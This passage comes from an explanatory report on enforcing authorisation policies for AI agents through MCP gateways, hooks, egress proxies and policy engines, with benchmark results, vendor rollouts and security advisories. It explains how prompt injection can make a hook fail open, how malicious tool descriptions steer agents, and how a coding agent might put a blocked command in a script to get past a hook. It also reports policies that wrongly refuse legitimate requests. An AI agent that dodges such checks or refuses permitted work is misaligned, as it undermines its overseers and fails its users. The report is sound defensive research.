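| Egress proxy | 1,173 | 367 | 0 | 367 |
| Hook | 347 | 1,188 | 857 | 331 |

Most of the gaps in the gateway and hook come from how Shaw tested them. An operator can tell the gateway where each tool sends data, but the adapter left that setting empty. The hook can work out a file path or web address when a coding agent uses its own file and web tools, but the adapter presented every call as an MCP tool call. Shaw distinguished these gaps from the rest by reading the source code and did not test the missing paths.

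Most of the products' own limits concern identity. For example, none of the three passes on the expiry time of a caller's credential. One of the proxy's limits is deliberate. The proxy determines a destination's network address itself instead of accepting the caller's claim about it.

The totals also depend on the mix of cases, more than half of which concern destinations. The gateway couldn't carry 93 of the 180 original cases, or about half, compared with 78% of all cases. For rules about arguments, such as Fernhill's refund limit, the gateway and proxy each carried all 266 cases and the hook carried 261. For rules about destinations, the proxy carried 831 of 859 cases, and the gateway and hook carried 3 each.

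Exact rules give consistent answers once the translation is right, because they only compare fields. A model used as a guard to judge calls may also be affected by how a call is written. *ToolRosetta* (2026) tests eleven such guards by presenting the same actions as typed calls, code and shell commands. Frontier models' judgements barely changed, but the false-positive rates of four of the five specialised guards shifted by 21 to 47 percentage points. If Fernhill put one of those four guards behind both its gateway and its hook, the same harmless action could be allowed at one and blocked at the other.

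### When a rule is "not applicable"

Suppose Legal writes a rule that Fernhill's send_report tool may send data only to the company's own servers. The service agent reaches the tool through a gateway like Oathpost's:

1. The agent calls send_report with an outside address among the arguments.
2. The gateway forwards the tool's name and arguments to the decision point. Nobody has told it that one of those arguments is a destination, so it leaves the destination field empty.
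3. The rule about destinations has nothing to check, so the decision point marks it "not applicable".
4. No other rule objects, and the decision point allows the call.

The egress proxy would have supplied the destination, and the same rule would then have blocked the request. Oathpost's test suite wouldn't report this as a fault, because two of its cases expect a call without a destination to pass, and the wrapper, gateway and hook all give the same result for both. The log shows that the rule didn't apply, so an auditor could find the gap, but only after the report had been sent.

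Rules about call history can lapse in a similar way. Oathpost keeps its counters of recent calls in a separate store. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) explains that if that store is unavailable, the decision point treats the counters as zero and marks the affected rules "not applicable", unless the role is set both to enforce and to fail closed. A cap on refunds per hour would stop working until the store came back.

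A missing field can also disable a prohibition in Cedar, which skips policies that cause errors. According to Cedar's documentation, if errors led to refusals, an application working well with 100 policies could start denying every request because of a fault in the 101st. The engine reports the error alongside its answer, so the application can still refuse the call.

One Cloud Please gives an example in which a rule forbids connections to an administrators' endpoint unless a field shows that the caller is on the administrators' network. For everyone else, the application omits the field instead of setting it to false. The prohibition fails with an error, and a general permit lets the outsider in. Fernhill could avoid this by testing whether the field exists:

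```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Reports___send_report",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
) unless {
  context.input has destination &&
  context.input.destination == "reports.fernhill.example"
};
```

If the destination is missing, the first half of the condition is false, Cedar never evaluates the second half, and the prohibition applies.

*xacml to authzen* describes how to connect XACML systems to AuthZEN, a newer standard interface between enforcement points and decision points. It uses a stricter convention, which by default turns every XACML answer except "Permit" into a refusal, including "NotApplicable". But this covers only the answer for the whole request, so a policy that lost a destination rule could still return an overall "Permit".

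Agent frameworks can also lose information from a tool's result. Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, followed 18 designed tool results through four Python frameworks and found 13 cases where the software at the end lacked information it needed. Google's framework was the only one with no such failures in the main tests. If Fernhill's approval tool returned a structured "approved: false" and the framework turned it into plain text, a wrapper looking for the "approved" field might not find it.

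### A hook that failed before asking

Oathpost's hook produced no decision on five of the generated cases. The hook runs its own check before contacting the decision point, and an unusual but valid input made that check fail. The other three interception points sent the same calls to the decision point, which denied them and recorded the denials.

The outcome depended on the fail mode. In a fail-closed session, the hook refused the call but left no decision record. Under Oathpost's fail-open default, the hook returned no verdict and only increased a counter of evidence gaps. The coding agent would then have applied its own permission settings, and the call might have run. Shaw demonstrated this using only the hook and a simulated decision point, so the study doesn't show how often a real coding agent would run the call.

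The agent chooses its own arguments, so an attacker could use prompt injection to trigger such a failure deliberately. Fernhill's usual monitoring might not detect it, because the decision point would be running normally with the right rule loaded. Shaw recommends setting every enforcing role to fail closed and watching the gap counter. The advice for people who build these systems is to look closely at any check that runs before the decision point, since it may rest on wrong assumptions about what the decision point accepts.

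None of the original cases exposed this defect, which is the best argument in the study for generating test cases automatically.

### Comparing requests as well as decisions

Shaw also introduced ten kinds of fault into the gateway, proxy and hook to check whether the tests would detect them. One fault removed all the arguments from the request sent to the decision point. This could have affected 217 cases, but the decision differed from the wrapper's in only 120 of them.

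The other 97 went unnoticed until the suite compared the recorded request with the original call. Suppose Fernhill's gateway loses every argument:

| Call | Correct decision | Decision without the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Service agent looks up order 5120 | Allow: it may look up any order | Allow |
| Coding assistant requests a $300 refund | Deny: it may not issue refunds | Deny |

If a test compared only decisions, the gateway would pass on both calls. Then Legal adds a rule that the service agent may not open orders placed by employees. The gateway doesn't send the order number, so the new rule can't work, even though nobody has changed the gateway.

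When both requests and decisions were compared, the suite caught all 2,660 faults that could have made a difference. Shaw had designed the suite to catch these faults. A harder test used 149 small changes to the source code of the three interception points, applied one at a time, and the suite missed 73. Some of those changes were harmless, but others weren't. For instance, the original cases didn't detect when the gateway stopped reporting on whose authority a call was made, although some of the generated cases did.

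### Checking with two policy engines

Oathpost evaluates each request twice, once with an engine written in Python and once with Open Policy Agent. If the two disagree about which rules failed, the decision point returns an error instead of a decision.

To find out what this catches, Shaw made 350 small changes to the engines and the code they share. Of the 343 that gave a result, 228 (66%) made the engines disagree on at least one case, and 86 (25%) had no effect that any case detected, though an unknown number of those 86 were harmless.

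The double check can miss two kinds of error. Both engines use the same helper code for tasks such as interpreting network addresses, so a mistake there can give both the same wrong answer. Five changes of this kind were found only because somebody had written down the expected answer. The decision point also doesn't compare the changes a policy makes to arguments. If Fernhill's policy removed card numbers from outgoing emails and the Python engine stopped doing so, both engines would still allow the email. Oathpost uses the Python engine's version, so it would send the email with the card number.

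Shaw counts a disagreement as failing closed because the decision point returns an error instead of an answer. Although the decision point fails closed, the call may not be blocked. An enforcement point treats the error like any other missing answer, so under Oathpost's default fail mode the call goes ahead with an alert.

### How long a decision takes

Shaw timed 77 cases that all four interception points could carry, in five runs of 3,080 calls.

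| Interception point | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | 39.5 ms | 52.5 ms | 68.1 ms |
| Hook | 43.9 ms | 56.8 ms | 72.5 ms |
| Egress proxy | 54.7 ms | 73.9 ms | 90.8 ms |
| Gateway | 91.8 ms | 113.8 ms | 139.9 ms |

Everything ran on one Windows laptop with an Intel Core i9 processor and 16 GB of memory, so no request crossed a real network. The interception points also shared a process with the timing code, which probably made them look slower. The hook's figure excludes the time a coding agent takes to start it. The order of the four is therefore more informative than their measured times.

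The gateway's extra time isn't due to forwarding the call, because calls it refused took nearly as long (89.3 ms). Record-keeping takes up a large part of the time common to all four. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw found that writing the audit record took about 45% of the decision point's time under light load. Oathpost adds each customer's records to a single chain, one at a time. For one customer, the decision point sustained a median of 58.5 decisions per second while answering 99% of them within half a second.

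Oathpost could answer sooner if it didn't wait for the database to save each record to disk. When Shaw tried this and crashed the database, the log lost a total of seven decisions over five runs, all of which clients had already received. Every chain still passed its tamper check, because removing the newest records leaves a shorter but valid chain.

### Designing for the same answer

Consistency can also be a design goal from the start. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, consider an agent that can do the same thing by filling in a form on screen, running a command, calling an API, running a script or calling an MCP tool. A refund in their design would go as follows:

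1. A translator for the chosen route converts the request into a standard description of its effect. The description has ten fields, including who is acting, on what, how much and who receives it. If a field is missing, the translator rejects the request.
2. The policy evaluates the effect without any information about the route.
3. If the policy allows the refund, the system issues a ticket that is valid for that route only.
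4. Just before the refund happens, the system translates the request again and checks that nothing relevant has changed, such as the state of the order.
5. The payment service returns a receipt. Without one, the system reports the outcome as uncertain, because the money may already have gone out.

The ticket is tied to a route because routes can have different defaults. By default, a web form might refund one item while a command refunds the whole order. If the agent tries to use the form's ticket with the command, the system cancels the ticket and the agent has to ask again.

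Zhu and Wang prove that two requests with the same effect, made in the same circumstances, get the same decision. This follows almost directly from step 2. The difficulty is in the assumptions, including that the company has listed every route and that every translator describes the effect correctly. Step 1 would have stopped the send_report call if the translator had omitted the destination, but it would accept a field with an explicit neutral value, such as "none".

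In tests with 12 kinds of effect and 5 interfaces, all 1,732 scenarios ended as intended in both versions of the software. The translators rejected all 720 deliberate faults, such as a missing field or the wrong command. A model of a simpler design, with a shared policy but without tickets or later checks, handled 1,440 scenarios correctly but failed when the agent switched routes, when circumstances changed after approval, and when permitted actions added up to a forbidden one. Zhu and Wang chose how many scenarios of each kind to include, so these figures don't predict how often a shared policy would fail in practice. They have kept their code and test records private, so outsiders can't check the results.

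The translators accept only structured requests, not free-form shell commands. Zhu and Wang advise companies to replace shell access with a fixed set of operations or exclude it from the guarantee. Either choice would be awkward for Fernhill's coding assistant, which does much of its work in a shell.

A more modest approach is to standardise the translation. In July, Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, announced draft specifications for converting requests from MCP and other protocols into AuthZEN requests. A tool can carry its own conversion rules, so that each gateway's developers don't have to invent them. In the format of an earlier draft, Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, Fernhill's refund tool might include:

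```
"x-coaz-mapping": {
  "subject":  [{ "type": "'user'", "id": "token.sub" }],
  "resource": [{ "type": "'order'", "id": "params.arguments.order" }],
  "context":  [{ "agent": "token.client_id",
                 "amount": "params.arguments.amount" }]
}
```

Any gateway that followed these rules would send the decision point the same user, order, agent and amount. An invalid expression has to cause an error, but if the payments team forgot the line with the amount, the remaining lines would still be valid and every gateway would leave the amount out.

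AuthZEN doesn't standardise the policy language, so two decision points could accept the same request and still apply different rules. It does distinguish refusals from malformed requests, as Olivier explains, so a gateway can't confuse the two. Notes from the AuthZEN working group's January meeting, *wg meeting 20260129* (2026), propose certifying decision points with a known request, such as Alice asking to view record 123, and an expected answer. A decision point could pass that test and still approve an $800 refund at Fernhill if the gateway in front of it had dropped the amount from the request.

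## Experiments on safety, usefulness and cost

Even if every enforcement point at Fernhill applied the policy correctly, the policy could still reduce the amount of useful work agents complete. An agent might abandon a job after one refusal or repeat the refused call for an hour. Two experiments from 2026 measure separate parts of this loss. The OBPE trial ran the same agents with and without an authorisation policy. GatewayBench compared gateways that present tools to agents in different ways, but didn't test authorisation policies.

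### The OBPE trial

Millstone and colleagues at Redpanda Data tested their own design in August. Their agents handled requests in mock versions of Jira, which software teams use to track work, and ServiceNow, which companies use for IT support. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini. The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and protections, running 71 tasks three times in each, for 3,621 trials.

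A trial counts as a *trace failure* if its log shows any of these events:

- protected data entered the agent's context
- the agent's answer contained an exact protected value
- a forbidden change to the Jira or ServiceNow records went through

Suppose Maria asks the sales agent about a customer's deliveries, and the customer's record includes a private note about debts. If the agent reads the note but leaves it out of its answer, that is still a trace failure, because the note is now in the agent's context and could end up in a later email.

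In the main comparison, every agent's prompt included six rules on handling data, and half of the trials also used OBPE. Some other trials used neither the rules nor OBPE.

| Share of trials | No rules, no OBPE | Rules in the prompt | Rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the agent's context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
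| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |

The rules in the prompt made the agents much more discreet in their answers but barely changed what they read or did. Adding OBPE nearly eliminated trace failures, although agents could still infer some protected facts from data they were allowed to see.

Because many of the 71 tasks are variations on one another, the main analysis groups them into 35 scenarios and weights each scenario equally. By this measure, OBPE reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). The raw gap of 57.4 points is larger because scenarios with many tasks count for more in it. OBPE did better in 23 of the 34 scenarios that contributed to the comparison and tied in the other 11. Excluding every trial affected by the faulty test backend lowers the 41.2-point estimate to 40.5.

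In 20 of the tasks, another model played an attacker who could rephrase a request after each reply, for up to 15 turns. The attacker caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with only the prompt rules, and in 2 of 227 with OBPE. The attacker didn't know OBPE's policy, so an insider at Fernhill might be a harder test.

### How usefulness fell and rose at once

The trial measures usefulness in two ways. A task is *fulfilled* if the agent did what the user asked, even if policy forbade it. A task is *safe and useful* only if the agent completed allowed work without a trace failure and without revealing a protected fact by paraphrasing it.

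Suppose the sales agent gets ten requests. Three are harmless, five involve records with private notes, and two ask for bulk exports that Legal forbids.

| | Fulfilled | Safe and useful |
|---|---|---|
| Without OBPE, the agent does all ten jobs, reading the notes and exporting the data | 10 | 3 |
| With OBPE, the agent can't export anything or see the notes, and it botches one job because a record looks incomplete | 7 | 7 |

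In the trial, too, fulfilment fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, while safe and useful completion rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. With each scenario weighted equally, the rise was 21.8 points (confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2).

Part of the fall in fulfilment was unavoidable, because OBPE was supposed to deny or hold the requested action in 12 of the 71 tasks. Even a perfect agent could have fulfilled only 83% of the 71. The agents fulfilled none of those 12 tasks. They succeeded in 71.7% of trials on the 54 tasks where OBPE narrowed the request or the response, and in 90.0% on the five tasks where it changed nothing.

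Enforcement itself may have caused some of the failures on the 54 narrowed tasks. Millstone and colleagues warn that an agent can mistake a filtered view for a complete one. If OBPE returns 20 of Fernhill's 50 Norwegian customers, the agent may tell Maria there are only 20.

Both measures of usefulness depend on a language model's judgement. The main judge was Claude Opus 4.8. With GPT-5 as a second judge, the rise in safe and useful completion was 19.1 points. The two judges agreed in 87.2% of trials on whether the agent had fulfilled its task, and no person resolved the disagreements. The evidence for trace failures is stronger because it comes from logs.

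### Checking before the agent sees the data

In another set-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each of the agent's messages and could replace the unsafe ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, 58.6% of these trials still had a trace failure, compared with none under OBPE. The reviewer acted too late to remove a secret from the agent's context or undo a change to a record. It also needed 930 extra model calls, while OBPE needed none.

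The researchers then added OBPE's controls to the same agent one layer at a time:

| Controls | Trials without a trace failure | Safe and useful |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse calls, narrow queries and filter records | 46.7% | 21.8% |
| Also remove fields | 69.4% | 37.6% |
| Also mask values and restrict what agents may write | 88.6% | 51.9% |
| Also mask patterns in text, such as passwords | 100% | 63.0% |

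This result counts against a gateway that can only allow or refuse a call, because it has even less control than the setup in the first row. In most of these tasks, the agent was entitled to a record but not to everything in it. A company with Cedar rules on AgentCore would need response interceptors to get the same protection. The 100% in the last row depends on the tasks, since a pattern that matches passwords won't match a secret written in ordinary words.

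### Flattened and hierarchical gateways

How a gateway presents tools also affects an agent's work. A *flattened* gateway gives the agent every tool description at once, while a *hierarchical* gateway gives it a few tools for finding the others. With a hierarchical gateway, Fernhill's service agent might refund a tent by searching for "refund", reading the description of issue_refund and then calling that tool.

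*GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen et al., 2026) compares four flattened gateways, including AgentCore and agentgateway, with three hierarchical ones, Enkrypt, Strata and Bifrost, all in their default configuration. The benchmark has 524 tasks, but the main results come from single runs of 450 of them, which involve customer management, finance and travel. A third of the 450 are ordinary tasks and the rest contain attacks.

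To imitate a large company's collection of tools, the researchers also added up to 1,500 tools irrelevant to the task, with descriptions copied from real MCP servers. The table gives averages for agents using GPT-5.4. Tokens here are the small pieces of text that a model processes, not access tokens.

| | Flattened | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed, no added tools | 87.2% | 85.1% |
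| Ordinary tasks completed, 1,500 added tools | 83.3% | 85.6% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded, no added tools | 47.2% | 30.9% |
| Tokens per turn, from no added tools to 1,500 | 8,300 to 233,300 | 9,100 to 12,600 |
| Time per task, from no added tools to 1,500 | 20.8 to 64.1 seconds | 30.1 to 38.7 seconds |

Task completion differs little in single runs, but token use differs greatly. With a flattened gateway, each extra tool added about 150 tokens per turn, because its description stayed in the agent's context even when the agent didn't use it. AgentCore offers a search tool, but GPT-5.4 used it in only 19 of 1,800 runs, probably because the full tool list was already in its context.

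With no added tools, flattened gateways were faster because the agent didn't have to search. That result is probably more relevant to Fernhill's service agent. If its gateway already hides the tools the agent isn't allowed to use, the remaining dozen would fit easily in its context, and a hierarchical gateway would mostly slow it down.

Indirect attacks reach the agent through a tool's description or data that a tool returns. Nearly all of the difference between the two kinds of gateway came from malicious descriptions. With no added tools, these attacks succeeded 53.9% of the time through flattened gateways and about 31% through hierarchical ones, where the agent reads fewer descriptions. Bifrost did best, partly because it shortens descriptions, which can cut off the malicious part.

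When the attack was in returned data, the results for the two kinds of gateway differed by no more than about three points. A hierarchical gateway would therefore do little about an attack hidden in white text in a customer's email. It would still need a policy to decide whether the agent may issue a refund.

The results also depend heavily on the model. With the older GPT-5.1 and the same harness, agents completed 47.5% of ordinary tasks through hierarchical gateways and 75.3% through flattened ones. Attacks also failed more often through hierarchical gateways, largely because the agents struggled to find and use any tool, including those the attacks required. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, and the results may differ with them.

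### How often a policy refuses legitimate work

The OBPE trial can't provide a rate of false refusals, because only five of its tasks should have passed unchanged. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) measures this rate directly, with 555 requests that a policy gateway should permit and 1,093 adversarial ones. The results depend on a risk threshold, and lower thresholds are stricter:

| Threshold | Adversarial requests stopped | Legitimate requests refused |
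|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 37.7% |
| 75, the chosen setting | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 90 | 73.7% | 3.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 75 to 50 would stop about 187 more adversarial requests and refuse about 183 more legitimate ones.

In a separate test, the researchers replayed the correct tool calls for the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, without a model, so every refusal came from the policy. The gateway allowed all the calls in 91 tasks. Five of the other six tasks involved inviting someone to Slack using an email address from a web page. NOMOS's rules also did badly on Slack, for much the same reason.

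False refusals can also happen when two enforcement layers permit different actions. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), the policy gate allowed all 54 legitimate tasks, but the sandbox behind it would have stopped six. The gate allowed work in the workspace and the temporary folder, while the sandbox let the agent write only in the session's directory. If Fernhill's gateway permits something that its firewall blocks, developers will see the same kind of failure and may blame the wrong team.

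A very restrictive policy can prevent most attacks but also stop agents from completing ordinary tasks. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) describes a system that checks tool calls against rules written in Lean, the proof language also used for Tether. In one test, agents could read records but couldn't change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. At a simulated phone company, where ordinary tasks rarely involved changes, agents completed about 75% of them with or without LeanGuard, and the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

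Enforcement can help agents complete more tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case where simple Python checks improved both safety and task success by blocking actions that would have silently corrupted the database and made the task impossible to finish.

### What agents do after a refusal

LeanGuard's main experiment is the best available trial of how agents react to a refusal, because it varies the message while keeping the policy the same. Sankar and colleagues ran 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the benchmark also used in the NOMOS tests, with each of five Qwen models. One group of agents had no check on their calls. A second group were told only that a blocked call hadn't run. A third were also told which rule they had broken and given a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

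| | No check | Refusal without a reason | Refusal with the rule and a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | None | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions that later went through properly | None | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |

When agents were blocked without being given a reason, they often tried again. One small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 different actions. When agents were given the rule and a hint, they repeated themselves less and were more likely to supply what was missing. The improvement in recovered actions is statistically significant, but the two-point difference in completed tasks is not.

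Many of the refused actions should never have gone through, so the 9.1% recovery rate is not as bad as it sounds. For example, an agent can't make a non-refundable ticket refundable by asking the customer another question. The more useful result is that refusals significantly reduced task completion, compared with no check, only when they came without explanations. However, all five models come from one family, and the customers were simulated.

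*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 70 attack cases with one model. After a refusal, the agent completed the user's task in 50.0% of cases when it received an explanation, 32.5% when it received only a generic denial, and 34.9% when it received no message.

LeanGuard can also search for a small change that would make a refused call comply with the policy, and prove that the changed call complies. In replays of the experiment, it found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, usually within a few milliseconds. Most of these changes sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the suggestions, so their benefit is untested. Fernhill would also have to decide which changes are acceptable, because lowering an $800 refund to $500 satisfies the refund rule but cheats the customer.

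#### The wording of a refusal

Newer models seem to take error messages quite literally. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested five OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra. In one scenario, a service rejected a tool call until the agent logged in again.

When the message gave only the cause, no agent recovered. Adding "Please re-authorize to continue" raised recovery to 28%, and naming the login tool raised it to 53%. In another scenario, the message included an instruction to run a terminal command, but the agent had no terminal. Both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.5 had a login tool that would have solved the problem, but GPT-6 Astra recovered in only 6% of those trials, compared with 58% for GPT-5.5.

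These were ordinary errors, so the researchers counted stopping as a failure. Stopping is the right response when a policy forbids an action outright, but Fernhill's refund rule has an approval route, which the refusal can mention. Xu and Wu's results suggest that a refusal naming a step the agent can take, such as "Call request_approval for this order first", would work better than one that only states the cause, such as "Refunds above $500 need approval".

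#### Coding agents that keep going

Coding agents rarely give up when the operating system blocks them. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks, first without restrictions and then with restrictions common in large companies. Under the strictest policy, agents could reach only approved websites, could write only to certain folders and could not act as administrators. They received the usual system errors but no explanation.

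Seven of the tasks became impossible. On the other 82, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The share of runs that stopped early barely changed (2.4% and 2.7%), but more runs hit the time limit or ended with a wrong solution. Agents that encountered the network restriction encountered it an average of 10.5 times per run.

Under the strictest policy, Grok 4.5's success rate across all 89 tasks fell by only 7.1 percentage points, but its average cost per task rose by 167%. The researchers read 200 restricted runs by another agent and found that nearly all of the extra cost in those runs came from workarounds, such as building software from source because the agent couldn't download it.

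Those workarounds were within the rules, but the same persistence could be a problem for Fernhill if a hook blocks a command and the coding assistant then puts it in a script, where the hook can't read it.

A company can partly predict how much a policy will reduce task success before it runs any agents. Each task came with a reference solution, which the researchers replayed under the strictest policy. Where the solution still worked, agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. Where it failed but another solution existed, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Fernhill could replay its developers' usual build and test commands in the same way.

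Weaker agents can use a lot of computation responding to refusals and still fail to complete their tasks. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a model judged each action of two small open-weight agents and sent rejected actions back for revision. At best, agents completed 21% of tasks after a rejection, and almost none on some retail tasks. The full system used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as an agent working alone. After three attempts in a turn, the system accepted the last action regardless so that the test could continue. In a real deployment, this would be a fail-open rule that an agent could trigger by persisting.

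### From benchmarks to everyday traffic

Benchmarks contain far more attacks than a normal working day. Suppose Fernhill's agents make 2,000 legitimate requests a day and attackers make three. At the rates in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, a threshold of 75 would refuse 94 legitimate requests a day. A threshold of 50 would refuse 753 but stop about one more attack every two days. Fernhill's rates might differ, because they depend on what its agents do and how good its rules are.

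The services in the OBPE trial were also simpler than real ones. Each run began with a fresh copy of invented records, and the researchers fixed the policies and data descriptions in advance. At Fernhill, by contrast, the payments team might rename a field without telling whoever maintains the refund rule. The trial also didn't measure the delay OBPE adds to each call.

Approvals are the largest gap in the evidence for Fernhill, whose main rule depends on them. Only two of the 71 OBPE tasks required approval, and the trial didn't cover what happens after a manager agrees. Nobody measured how long managers took to answer, or whether the customer was still waiting by then. Millstone and colleagues expect tired approvers to start approving everything, in which case Fernhill's refund rule would stop no refunds, even though the logs would show it working.

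## Reports from deployed systems

Benchmarks can't show whether a company's staff will use a gateway or what happens when the gateway has a flaw. Evidence on staff use comes mostly from companies describing their own rollouts, and companies rarely publish the ones that went badly. Security advisories and incident reports provide the evidence on gateway flaws. An advisory shows that a flaw existed and which versions had it, but usually not whether anyone exploited it.

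### MoonPay's rollout

MoonPay is a payments company that moves funds between ordinary money and digital assets for more than 30 million customers. Agentic AI Foundation's *AI Governance in Regulated Industry*, published in September 2026, describes how it brought its employees' agents under one system. MoonPay wrote the account together with Speakeasy, which sells the system, so it is partly an advertisement. The rollout went in this order:

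1. MoonPay's security team first controlled AI use in the browser. That stopped being enough when employees used MCP to connect assistants directly to email, calendars and messaging. The team had no reliable list of the MCP servers in use and no record of what agents did with them.
2. The team tested Speakeasy's system for 30 days with real agents, against criteria it had written in advance. The system had to work with the AI tools employees used, detect personal, payment-card and health data, enforce rules on MCP servers, and export an audit trail.
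3. MoonPay connected the system to the company's login service, moved its custom tool servers behind the gateway, and began logging tool calls, users, prompts and results.
4. It then extended the system to the whole company in a single rollout.

The gateway now handles connections from Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Administrators set permissions by server, tool and team, and the gateway blocks unapproved servers by default. Centralisation also helped when MCP deprecated its automatic method of registering clients. Speakeasy's system moved to the replacement, so MoonPay did not have to plan a migration.

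MoonPay reports more than 200 MCP servers, 5,000 connections and 60,000 agent sessions under the system. These figures are good evidence that one gateway can serve agents from several makers across a company, but they don't show whether it prevented any harm, because they don't include how many calls it blocked or how many of those were legitimate. The article recommends starting in observe mode but gives no results from MoonPay's own use of that mode. MoonPay was still planning to add detection and response policies to its monitoring, so much of what it had centralised by September was visibility.

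Fernhill would probably get the same early benefit. Before anyone enforced a refund limit, the security team would have a list of the tool servers that developers had connected to their coding assistants.

### Who approves a tool and who owns it

Cloudflare describes its own staff's use of MCP in more detail, though it sells the products involved. According to Cloudflare's *Scaling MCP adoption* (2026), the company decided early on that tool servers on employees' own machines were a security liability, because each employee chose which software to run and when to update it. A central team now maintains a shared platform. To make an internal system available to agents, an employee gets approval from an AI governance team, copies a template, writes the tool definitions and deploys the server. The template blocks write actions by default and includes audit logging.

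Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* explains that the company built a further check before it expanded agents' write access, because it couldn't depend on every employee to configure every agent perfectly. WriteGuard assigns each tool a risk tier. It passes reads through unchanged, labels permitted writes as an agent's work and logs them, and blocks critical actions before the tool runs. InfoQ (2026) quotes Cloudflare's engineers as saying that they didn't build these controls into their GitLab server because they needed the same controls for Jira, the company wiki, Google Workspace and every later server, and separate versions would have behaved inconsistently.

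Microsoft's account of its own deployment focuses on ownership. The owner of a tool server declares what it does, what data it uses, how callers log in and where it runs. Reviewers approve that description, and any later change to the tool's metadata triggers another review. This would help when a change to a tool might break a policy rule, a problem the controlled trials left out. If Fernhill's payments team renamed the refund tool's amount field, for example, a reviewer would check whether the $500 rule still worked.

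Microsoft says it is still working toward complete logs of tool calls and automatic detection of unknown servers. It reports faster reviews and fewer unapproved servers but gives no figures.

### Staff who go around the gateway

An employee can connect an agent to a new tool server with one line of configuration. In *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it*, Gerstenhaber and Johnson distinguish two ways this can undermine a gateway. Dan might find a documentation server online and add it to his coding assistant, though nobody at Fernhill has approved it. Cloudflare calls this shadow MCP. He might also connect to the approved order server at its own address, which skips the gateway's tool list, data checks and audit log. Cloudflare calls this portal bypass, after its gateway product.

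A network proxy can find and block connections to unapproved servers. Stopping Dan's direct connection to the order server also requires the order server to reject requests that don't come through the gateway.

Cloudflare first searched its logs for web addresses containing "mcp", which missed servers without "mcp" in their addresses. Its proxy now looks for the header that carries the MCP version. The proxy still misses tool servers on the employee's own machine, connections outside the company's network, traffic it can't decrypt, and the first request from some older clients. Administrators can review direct connections in the log before blocking any.

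Some employees may go around a gateway because it doesn't reach the tools they need. Until August, Cloudflare's portal didn't support services that require an administrator to register each client by hand, and it still couldn't reach servers on private networks. Blocking every direct connection at that point would have stopped legitimate work. When someone connects to an unapproved server, Microsoft sends them a "friendly nudge" and a way to register it. Fernhill could use its log of direct connections to find tools to add. Neither Cloudflare nor Microsoft gives figures on how many employees go around its gateway.

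### Flaws in the gateway itself

Docker MCP Gateway runs tool servers in containers, isolated environments meant to limit what a program can reach on its host machine. Each container starts from an image, a packaged copy of the software with a label describing it. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN648* (2026) reproduces Docker's advisory on a serious flaw in the gateway, CVE-2026-55887.

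This happened because the gateway accepted both a description and settings that determine what a container may access from the label. Anyone who built a malicious image could therefore give its container access to the whole host machine and run code there with full administrator rights. Docker fixed this in version 0.42.2, which reads only descriptive information from the label.

Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that attackers could exploit only if the victim used a malicious image. A researcher reported the flaw on 20 May, and Docker published its advisory 27 days later. The advisory doesn't mention any attacks that used the flaw.

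The damage would have happened while the gateway was starting a tool server, before any agent made a call, so a correct refund rule would not have prevented it. An earlier flaw, described in GitLab's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025), let a malicious website use the tools behind the gateway through a visitor's browser, though not in the gateway's default mode.

#### A compromised release

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies use mainly for calls to language models, but it can also connect agents to MCP tools. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in their build system that attackers had already compromised (*Security Update*, 2026).

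The malicious versions of LiteLLM contained code to collect passwords, cloud keys and other secrets from any machine that installed them. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. Companies that used the official container image were unaffected because it pins its dependencies to specific versions. The developers deleted the packages, replaced the maintainers' credentials and rebuilt their release process with isolated environments. They told affected users to replace every secret on the machine, which for a gateway could include the keys to every service behind it.

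#### Flaws that attackers used

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It added at least three LiteLLM flaws in 2026:

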